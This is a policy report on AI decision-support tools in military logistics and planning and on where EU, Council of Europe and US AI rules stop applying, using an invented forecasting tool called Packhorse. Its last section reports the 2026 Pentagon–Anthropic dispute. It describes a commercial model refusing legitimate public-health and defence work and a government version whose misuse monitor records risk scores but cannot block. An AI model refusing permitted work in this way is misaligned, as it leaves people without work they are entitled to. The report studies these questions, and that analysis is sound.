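# AI in Military Logistics and Decision Support: Where Civilian Safety Frameworks Stop Applying

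## What do AI tools for military logistics and planning do?

Military logistics is the work of supplying, moving and maintaining armed forces. It covers fuel, food, ammunition and spare parts, and the ships, aircraft and trucks that carry them. Military planning is the staff work that turns a commander's aim into a workable plan. Staff usually draw up several options, called courses of action, and compare them. Armed forces now use AI software for both logistics and planning, much of it from companies that also sell to airlines, retailers and offices.

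This software advises a person, who makes the decision. Much civilian AI law exempts military use. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that the international debate about military AI has long centred on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Tools that only inform a decision have had less attention.

A decision-support tool is software that analyses data and offers forecasts, options or recommendations to a person who decides. A model turns stock counts, maintenance records or weather reports into a forecast or proposal, which a planner or commander accepts, changes or rejects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Nadibaidze and colleagues illustrate the rule-based type with a formula that calculates an aircraft's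 range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Developers train a learned model on large volumes of past data, and it produces forecasts from the statistical patterns it picks up. A planner can redo the fuel calculation on paper, but nobody can do that with a large learned model, so the planner has to judge its output some other way.

The term "support" may also be misleading. It implies that the tool helps, but Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that in many cases AI seems to diminish the human role.

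### Four jobs

The first job of these tools is to forecast which parts will fail, how many the force will need, and when. In the United States, much of this forecasting is done by the Defense Logistics Agency, which supports $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year. The agency's chief information officer said in October 2026 that some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver (MeriTalk, 2026). A useful forecast for these parts therefore has to come years before the shortage. The agency wants to use predictive analytics to guide its purchases, but its officials mostly described preparing for this by choosing one authoritative source of data and getting different offices to keep records in the same way.

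The US Army describes a tool that is further along, Weapon System 360, which combines data on supplies, repair parts and industrial capacity to project how ready a given unit will be. Previously, the Army looked at whole fleets of equipment. In DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026), a military press release, Lt. Gen. Chris Mohan, who heads Army Materiel Command, says such analysis turns weeks of manual work into minutes. Marine Corps aviation is still prototyping its tools for parts supply and predictive maintenance. It has a strong reason to develop them, since on average only 62 to 64 per cent of its aircraft were fit for missions in April 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

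Software that schedules transport and stocks has to propose an action as well as a number. In late 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use, began a project to schedule transport flights with fewer empty legs. The unit's *Air Logistics Optimization Prototyped for DoD Leveraging Enterprise Commercial Solutions* (2025) describes the results. Google built the Navy an application that gathers flight requests, produces a schedule and revises it when weather or a breakdown disrupts it. Amazon adapted its internal air logistics engine for US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and cargo around the world. In a demonstration, some of Amazon's routes needed up to 50 per cent fewer aircraft, though that figure is a best case reported by the office that ran the project. By February 2025 Google's tool was moving toward a production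 contract, while Amazon was still prototyping.

A handful of Marine units manage stocks with a "logistics decision engine" that Tagup sells as Manifest, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). It helps planners decide which supplies to place where and when by matching maintenance records and inventories against data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts. Tagup claims the platform cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25 per cent. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is now testing whether it can work for a whole theatre and lay out alternative plans with their effects on readiness, cost and risk.

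That last function, generating and comparing courses of action, is the main purpose of the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool. The Defense Innovation Unit launched the programme in August 2025 with two regional commands and the Defense Logistics Agency, and early in 2026 it gave prototype contracts to Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs. The unit asked for software that anticipates needs, manages distribution weeks in advance, detects risks and lets staff ask what would happen if a plan went wrong (Jamison, 2026, *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*).

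A deployment plan may run to thousands of rows, and the software looks for points where movements collide or where one disruption would hit several kinds of supply at once. If a storm closes a port, it can suggest another route in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks, according to Lt. Col. James Toomey of US Northern Command in Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026). Toomey, whose staff give the developers feedback almost daily, also argues that the tool reduces bias, because officers who have worked hard on a plan want it to be chosen. That is a fair point about officers, but any ranking of plans still depends on the weight somebody gave to speed, cost and risk, and on which data went in. The prototype phase runs until at least March 2027.

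General language models, the technology behind public chatbots, do the fourth job, which is answering staff questions. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's central portal for them, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Staff use it to search documents and draft text. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has described loading papers into an AI tool and getting a draft report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports Michael's count of personnel who use any commercial AI tools, which rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million the following June, out of about 3.5 million. The count doesn't measure the quality of the drafts. A general model also has no fixed task. A supply officer can ask it how much fuel a battalion needs, and it will probably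 produce an answer even if nobody has tested it on that question.

Section 347 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to include commercially available logistics AI in two military exercises during that fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 347* (2025), gives priority to small or nontraditional software firms and requires protection for classified and sensitive data. The department had to brief Congress by 1 March 2026 on which exercises and products it had chosen and how it would measure the products' efficacy. Within 30 days of each exercise, the commander in charge must give Congress an assessment of the effect on readiness and operational success. The section does not require publication or require commanders to count wrong forecasts or bad recommendations, though the chosen measures might include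 such errors.

### Why supply is not a back office

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, welcomed section 347 and called logistics a "lower-risk, higher-reward application" of AI. That seems right for much of logistics, since a mistaken order for filters doesn't fire a weapon and someone can usually cancel it. But supply also determines which operations a force can attempt.

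In a small Marine Corps project, an officer at the 2nd Marine Logistics Group is developing the Logistics Capacity Estimator, which uses current unit data to show commanders whether their units can support a particular operation from their own resources, and why. DVIDS's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG* presents it as a way to give commanders more options, but it could also limit their options. If an estimate is too low, a commander may drop a feasible operation, and if it is too high, the unit may run short of resources halfway through.

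Over a whole war, too, a forecast of munitions stocks helps determine how long strikes can continue. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), said in September 2026 that US forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He asked whether the supply chains existed to sustain that pace for months or years, and called it a challenge. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that his answer was to connect logistics data all the way back to procurement, to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days.

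Stanley was speaking about Maven Smart System, the clearest case of one platform with both kinds of use. Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed Maven for intelligence and targeting. It gathers satellite images, drone video, reports and other feeds on a shared map, and it can rank the aircraft or other assets available for a strike. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user compares the options by time, distance and fuel, and can order the strike from the same screen. Supply data, in this case fuel, is therefore part of the targeting decision. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

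Maven has since spread well beyond targeting. Transportation Command began using it in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025), and ExecutiveGov lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. It is also the most established of the specialised tools here. Harper reports that a Pentagon official put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In March the deputy secretary ordered that it become a programme of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of that fiscal year. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to every command in October.

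A shared platform makes it easy to feed supply forecasts into strike recommendations, but it does not prove that this already happens, and none of these accounts describes it. It also means that "logistics software" and "targeting software" can refer to two screens of the same product.

### One forecasting tool, two customers

Some vendors already serve both military and civilian customers. Air Space Intelligence (2026), one of the two contractors for the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, also advertises products for airlines, an $875 million contract with the US aviation regulator and a project with the power company National Grid. To show what changes between such customers when the software stays the same, this report uses an invented tool called Packhorse. It forecasts demand for fuel and spare parts and proposes delivery schedules. Its maker sells the same version to an army and to a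 retailer that runs filling stations and sells car parts.

Packhorse takes in stock counts, past consumption and delivery times each night. A learned model estimates how much of each item every site will use. The tool then proposes a new delivery when

stock on hand and on order < expected daily use × delivery time in days + a reserve.

Suppose a site uses 10,000 litres of fuel a day, a delivery takes three days, and the reserve is 5,000 litres. Packhorse proposes an order once stock falls to 35,000 litres. A planner reviews the proposal and approves or changes it. This usually works well for the retailer.

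Weather and holidays can upset a retailer's forecasts, but an army also faces an opponent who disrupts its supplies deliberately. The opponent may destroy the bridge on the supply route. If delivery then takes six days, the depot should have reordered when it had 65,000 litres left. A depot that waited until 35,000 runs out after three and a half days and stays dry for two and a half more. An opponent could also tamper with the stock records, or simply watch for patterns in deliveries. The cheapest schedule is often a regular one, and a convoy that passes every Tuesday is easy to ambush. War on the Rocks' *Contested Logistics and the "Last Unmanned Mile"* starts from the premise that US forces in a Pacific war cannot count on uncontested access to their own depots and supply lines.

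The retailer also has years of daily sales data from every site, while the army's records come largely from peacetime. In a major war, the army would burn fuel and wear out parts at rates those records barely include. Some of the army's data are also secret. According to a Pentagon official who spoke at the conference Harper covered, the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. Packhorse's maker may therefore never see the cases in which its model goes wrong.

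Communications also fail. Filling stations report their sales throughout the day, but a dispersed unit under jamming may be unable to report for a week. Packhorse would then forecast from the last count it received, and the planner could not tell whether that count was current unless the screen showed its age.

If the retailer orders too little, it loses sales and finds out by the next morning, but an army that orders too little may strand vehicles under fire. Ordering too much is also dangerous, because each extra convoy exposes its drivers to attack and may take fuel from another unit. A flaw in how the software forecasts wartime demand can also go undetected through years of peace.

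This doesn't apply equally across an army. A peacetime warehouse at home, with good records and a working network, is much like the retailer's, and Packhorse would probably work about as well there. The differences grow as the army uses the tool closer to combat, and the same licence may cover all of these uses.

Every customer needs safeguards for Packhorse, such as oversight, evaluation and incident reporting. Oversight means that identifiable people have the authority, information and time to approve, limit or stop the use of a tool. Evaluation, which the military calls testing and evaluation, means gathering data on how a system behaves and judging the data against stated criteria. Incident reporting means recording near misses and events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, loss or mission failure, and sending the records to people who can act on them. When Packhorse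 counts one fuel delivery twice, the error is a near miss if a clerk corrects the order in time and an incident if the trucks stop.

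## At what point do civilian AI laws stop applying?

The same version of Packhorse can fall under civilian AI rules in one office and outside them in another. In the European Union, these rules do not apply when the purpose is military. In the United States, the rules for federal agencies do not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes systems critical to military or intelligence missions. A defence depot that uses Packhorse to order spare parts is probably outside the rules in the EU but inside them in the United States.

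### Europe's test is the purpose

Europe's main civilian AI law is the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). It places duties on providers, who develop a system or bring it to market, and on deployers, who use it. *Article 2* excludes AI systems in so far as they are marketed, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national ...". This exclusion applies to private contractors as well as ministries.

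"Exclusively" applies to each sale or use separately. Packhorse's maker sells to retailers as well as armies, so its sales are not exclusively military and it remains subject to the Act. An army that uses its copy only for defence is not. Recital 24 of the Act confirms both results. A provider that sells for both military and civilian purposes should comply with the Act, but this does not restrict what the army may do with the product. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not bind by themselves.

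The army may still benefit a little from buying software whose maker has met whatever civilian duties apply. But the maker will have met them for the software's declared purpose of forecasting demand at filling stations, and the army takes on no duties as a deployer. The maker could also offer a separate edition only to armed forces. Since the exclusion applies "with or without modification", that edition might not need to differ from the civilian one. The Act does not settle whether identical code under a second brand name is a separate system.

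The exclusion ends when someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian, policing or public-security purposes, even temporarily. The EU AI Act then applies and, under the recital, the new user should ensure that the system complies unless it already does. This would be difficult for a police force or a flood agency, which would normally rely on the provider's technical documentation. A developer that has only served armies may never have written any in the form the Act requires.

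A recent amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, may help. It kept the military exclusion but changed the rules for cases where someone turns another provider's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must now give the new provider documentation, warn it of known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that sold only to armies might also argue that it was never a provider under the Act.

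Some missions have more than one purpose. While the law was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a European civil-society organisation, asked whether a force that uses remote biometric identification on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission has a "military purpose". The recital in the final text lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a military system back under the Act, so the purpose seems to matter more than who uses the system. But the recital has no test for separating military from humanitarian use when both happen at once. For example, soldiers on a peacekeeping mission might use Packhorse to supply their own patrols and a flooded town from the same depot.

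### The model underneath

Some decision-support tools, including those that answer staff questions, run on general-purpose models. The AI Act separately requires developers of these models to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" but does not mention models. The natural reading is that a developer offering its model on the European market still has these duties even when one of its customers is an army. Only the European Commission can enforce them, as the European Union restated in the Omnibus.

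That gives an army limited protection, because the developer examines the model in general and has no duty to find out how well it plans fuel deliveries under fire. It is also unclear whether a defence contractor can demand the information that companies building on the model are entitled to under the Act, because the contractor's own system is excluded. A model that a developer trains solely for one defence ministry's use is probably outside the Act too. The exclusion does not mention such models, but the same article protects member states' competence over national security. Vendors' usage policies, which are contracts rather than law, may cover more than the Act does.

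### How much does the exclusion remove?

Excluding military logistics planning software from the Act removes very little protection, because the Act places few requirements on such software in civilian use.

Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, essential services, policing and migration, but not stock control or delivery planning.

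The infrastructure entry comes closest. It covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not motor fuel. The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A version of Packhorse that balanced gas supplies for a heating network might therefore qualify, but one that restocks filling stations almost certainly does not.

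The retailer's main remaining duty is to support its staff's AI literacy, though since the Omnibus it does not have to guarantee any particular level. The Act's bans also apply to the retailer, but they cover practices such as manipulation and do not affect fuel orders.

The exclusion removes more duties when a tool is used to evaluate people. Suppose Packhorse assigned delivery runs to drivers based on their past behaviour. If the retailer used this feature, it would be high-risk under the employment entry in Annex III, and the provider would have to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and design the system for human oversight. If an army used the same feature on its soldiers, the Act would impose none of these duties.

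Even this difference has mostly yet to take effect. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, so the European Union postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same type. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. As of October 2026, the high-risk duties therefore apply to neither armies nor civilian companies. The difference already exists for the bans, most of which have applied to civilian users since February 2025.

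### A treaty with a wider exclusion

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI, but Article 3 excludes matters of national defence.

The convention's exemption for national security is less absolute. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human-rights law. The convention therefore does not cover the use of Packhorse in a defence depot. If a police force later acquired the tool, the convention would normally cover its use, because it applies to public authorities. Each state that joins must put the convention's duties into its own law.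 A conference of the parties, which need not be members of the Council of Europe, reviews progress, but no treaty body can fine a vendor.

### America's test is the computer system

The United States has no general AI statute for private business. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary for everyone, including businesses and the armed forces.

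Federal agencies have binding rules for their own AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out these rules and covers the military departments too. Every agency must appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan.

For "high-impact" uses, an agency must also

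- test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment, with a review by someone outside the development team;
- monitor performance, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight;
- offer appeals to affected people where appropriate, and take feedback from users.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. An agency must stop a high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

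None of this applies to AI that an agency uses as a component of a national security system. The U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023) defines these systems by five kinds of function: intelligence, cryptology for national security, command and control of forces, equipment integral to a weapon, and anything else critical to directly fulfilling military or intelligence missions. The last category excludes routine administrative and business applications, and the law lists logistics among them, along with payroll, finance and personnel management.

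The civilian rules cover the Pentagon's ordinary business systems, including an unclassified program that reorders truck filters. But the exception for logistics doesn't extend to classified systems or to command and control. Vought's memorandum uses a parallel definition in another part of the U.S. Code, which adds systems that are classified at all times. If the Army moved Packhorse to a classified network, the civilian rules would stop applying to it, even if it still counted only filters. They would also stop applying if Packhorse became part of the system through which a commander directs forces, and neither test depends on how much harm a wrong forecast could do.

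Packhorse also has to count as AI. The memorandum excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so the reorder formula would not qualify on its own. But the expected daily use comes from a learned model, which does qualify, as does the function that relies on it.

The public can't easily find out about a depot's AI tool, even when these rules cover it. The Department of Defense must publish an AI strategy, but unlike the large civilian agencies, it does not have to list its AI uses there or in a public inventory. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, according to FedScoop, none of them from the department. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) does require the department to report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. If it keeps a use secret, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for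 each.

But a depot may never need a waiver, because a use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, safety or strategic resources. Human oversight does not automatically exclude a use from this category. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* describes how the government's personnel office applied this standard to hiring in August 2026. The output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, but it is if the official merely ratifies that work.

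That guidance concerns job applicants, but the same reasoning would suit Packhorse. The tool would be high-impact if its effect were significant enough and planners clicked "approve" forty times an hour without checking the stock records, but not if they checked the records before approving each order. The classification depends on how planners work when they are busy, and the department itself makes that judgement.

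The judgement is harder to avoid with fuel, because the memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions about transporting hazardous chemicals. That arguably covers a program that schedules fuel convoys. An official who disagrees must give the chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary as far as the law allows. Pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still follow the practices where it can. The exemption matters because several military logistics tools are still prototypes.

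A companion memorandum governs purchases. It directs agencies to seek contracts in which vendors disclose how they test and give the agency enough access and time for an independent evaluation, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. Those terms would help a depot buying Packhorse, but this memorandum also excludes national security systems.

The military's own rules apply to the systems that civilian AI laws exclude. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set up a parallel scheme under President Biden, with prohibited uses, high-impact uses and risk assessments before deployment. When Vought listed examples of policies for national security systems six months later, under President Trump, he omitted the framework and cited documents such as the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy and its directive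 on autonomous weapons. Of these two, only the strategy could cover a supply forecast, because the directive is about weapons.

### Packhorse in five places

The table applies these rules to five uses of the same software. "Chief AI officer" means the one in the agency concerned.

| Use | EU AI Act | US federal AI rules | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Applies, almost certainly without high-risk duties | No general AI statute; NIST's framework is voluntary | EU: national market surveillance authority. US: courts and regulators, under general consumer and contract law |
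| Civil-protection agency | Applies; high-risk if the tool sets priorities for emergency crews | Vought's memorandum, if the agency is federal | EU: national market surveillance authority. US: chief AI officer and OMB |
| Defence depot, routine purchasing | Probably outside | Vought's memorandum, without the public inventory, if the system is unclassified | EU: the national defence ministry, under its own rules. US: chief AI officer and OMB |
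| Theatre campaign plan | Outside | Outside, as a national security system | The military chain of command |
| Resale to police | Applies; high-risk for certain judgements about people | Vought's memorandum, if the force is federal | EU: for high-risk policing tools, usually a data protection authority. US: chief AI officer and OMB |

A small change in how the civil-protection agency uses Packhorse can change whether it counts as high-risk. Annex III covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set the order in which they go out. It does not list forecasting how much diesel each fire station needs. But during a large wildfire, there may be too little diesel for every station, and managers may use Packhorse's ranking to decide who gets it. They then come close to using it to decide which crews go out. Even if the tool is high-risk, an agency that buys an unchanged version in November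 2027, just before the high-risk duties begin, would have until August 2030 to comply.

The EU and the United States treat AI that orders parts for a military depot differently. The EU exclusion has no exception for routine business, and buying parts for an army looks like a defence purpose even when the part is an air filter. The American exclusion does have such an exception, so the American rules cover the same purchase. The difference may be small in practice, because a depot whose planners really do check the orders can conclude that the minimum practices don't apply.

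A theatre campaign plan is outside both sets of rules. In the United States, it would normally be excluded both because it is classified and because it is part of command and control. A wrong forecast could do the most damage here. If a clerk double-counts a fuel delivery and the error passes from the depot's records into the campaign plan, the resulting harm falls outside the civilian rules, even though the error began in a system they cover.

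The EU AI Act applies again when a military system is resold to police, but it requires little if they only use the system to forecast fuel for patrol cars. If they bought a military platform that combines camera feeds and reports on a map, and used it to profile suspects, they would need documents and tests that the army never had to ask for, because Annex III lists profiling in criminal investigations. It is unclear when those duties would begin. The amended Act gives extra time to systems that were on the market before the deadline, but does not address whether an earlier, purely military sale counts. In the United States, the federal memorandum would cover the FBI but not a city police department, which would be subject to state and local law.

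### Why governments leave defence out

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The European Union cites this in the recital, along with the special character of defence policy. The treaty provision is a strong reason for the EU not to regulate armies. But a national parliament could still write AI rules for its own forces, so the treaty is not a reason for a country to have none.

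Secrecy is a practical concern because the records an inspector would need to judge a wartime forecast could reveal stock levels and planned operations. That is a good reason to keep details from the public, and perhaps from civilian inspectors, but a weaker reason to drop the underlying duty, since an army can test a tool in secret. OMB's rule on waivers also shows that an agency can publish the number of waivers without naming the systems.

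Governments also argue that international law is the better framework, and the recital applies this argument to both lethal force and other military AI. The argument is persuasive for weapons, since the law of armed conflict has detailed rules on whom and what a force may attack. It is much weaker for supply forecasts, because that law sets no acceptable error rate for predicting demand for spare parts, and most of it does not apply in a peacetime depot.

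Legal critics say the exclusion is too broad. IViR's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from a law institute at the University of Amsterdam, argues that it contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. In the 2020 *Privacy International* judgment, the EU's highest court held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. IViR also argues that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which it covers. A tool that plans supplies for soldiers guarding railway stations could be described as serving either.

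*Automating Authority*, a report on police and border agencies by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, argues more broadly that the EU is building the infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view and that such systems will reinforce discrimination. These objections are strongest where a tool identifies, profiles or ranks people. They apply much less to a tool that orders filters for a depot, which the Act would hardly have regulated anyway.

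Other law still applies to military AI. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, whatever software advised them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires its parties to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own policy. Supply forecasting software would rarely trigger such a review, though a platform that recommends strikes might.

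Procurement law applies more often, because armies buy much of this software. It governs how they choose a supplier and gives them an enforceable contract. An army buying Packhorse can require the maker, as a condition of purchase, to disclose test results and known failure modes and to give notice of changes to the model, even where no AI law requires this.

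## Do a vendor's own safety rules follow its model into military use?

Companies that sell general language models attach usage policies, which are contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. A military customer must follow these rules for as long as its contract includes them, whether or not any AI law applies.

In 2026 the US Department of Defense set out to remove vendors' own safety rules from its contracts. One supplier, Anthropic, refused to give up its last two. The lawsuits that followed made public an unusual amount of detail about the military version of a commercial model.

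These rules can matter for supply work too. Suppose the maker of Packhorse adds a chat window that runs on a commercial language model. A planner asks how many artillery shells the brigade will need next week and whether the trucks can carry them. The model might refuse because the question is about weapons, or it might give a wrong answer that nobody outside the unit hears about. Both outcomes depend partly on the model developer's safeguards.

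### The layers around a commercial model

Developers train their models to decline some requests. These refusals are part of the model, so every copy has them. Developers can also run separate monitoring software that checks what users type for misuse and may block the answer. Customers also agree to follow a usage policy.

Two further layers are the system card and the framework for severe risks. A system card is the developer's published report on how it tested a model and what faults it found. In a framework for severe risks, the developer commits to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and to adding safeguards before releasing a model that has them.

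*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what happens to Anthropic's protections. The facts it sets out were mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

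| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anthropic trains the model to decline some requests | Altered: Anthropic tailors the model to government work |
| Misuse monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Altered: records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Bars uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready" | Altered: fewer restrictions, but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
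| System card | Describes the model that Anthropic tested and released | Not among the protections the court listed |
| Framework for severe risks | Guides Anthropic's decisions on release and safeguards | Not among the protections the court listed |

A risk score that does not block anything and that the developer cannot see helps only if someone in the government reads it. The usage policy is also weak in practice, because Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the department uses Claude. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if someone reported it.

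Vendors have good reasons to change the refusals for government users. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic's position, describes court records of similar refusals in defence work, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can be a fault in a military tool, and the planner asking about artillery shells could get such a refusal.

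If a developer retrains a model to refuse less, the public system card's results on refusals no longer describe the military version, though its results on other abilities may still be a fair guide. The developer's framework for severe risks should still apply when it sells a model to an army, since the framework governs the developer's own decisions. But the framework may depend on safeguards such as real-time blocking, which Claude Gov doesn't have.

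### Any lawful use, within 30 days

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, which came with two other memoranda (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's other name for the Department of Defense. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes an "AI-first" programme at wartime speed, with seven "Pace-Setting Projects", more computing power and orders to open up data.

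The strategy's subsection on Responsible AI, the department's own programme for trustworthy AI, is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Judge Lin recounts that Hegseth used this subsection to order officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. Under such a provision, a supplier's usage policy cannot prohibit any use that the law permits.

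The strategy also requires the department to give its personnel the latest frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, within 30 days of public release. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, this is partly a response to China's military build-up. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that the department had never used AI to its full potential and should give its two million employees access to companies' best models.

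These two demands make each other riskier. Thirty days is little time to find out where a new model fails at military work, and the contract clause removes the developer's power to prohibit uses the model isn't ready for. Requiring only that a use be lawful also gives very little protection in logistics, since a planner may lawfully rely on an untested model's answer.

### The dispute with Anthropic

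In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to offer Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

From December to early March, Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

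Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the department Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

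Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential.

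Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

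Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court management of how the department obtains AI during a war.

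### Two laws and two rulings

The law at issue in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the law targets covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before acting.

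The department's reasons had also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has it, and in his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin's ruling does not require the department to buy Claude.

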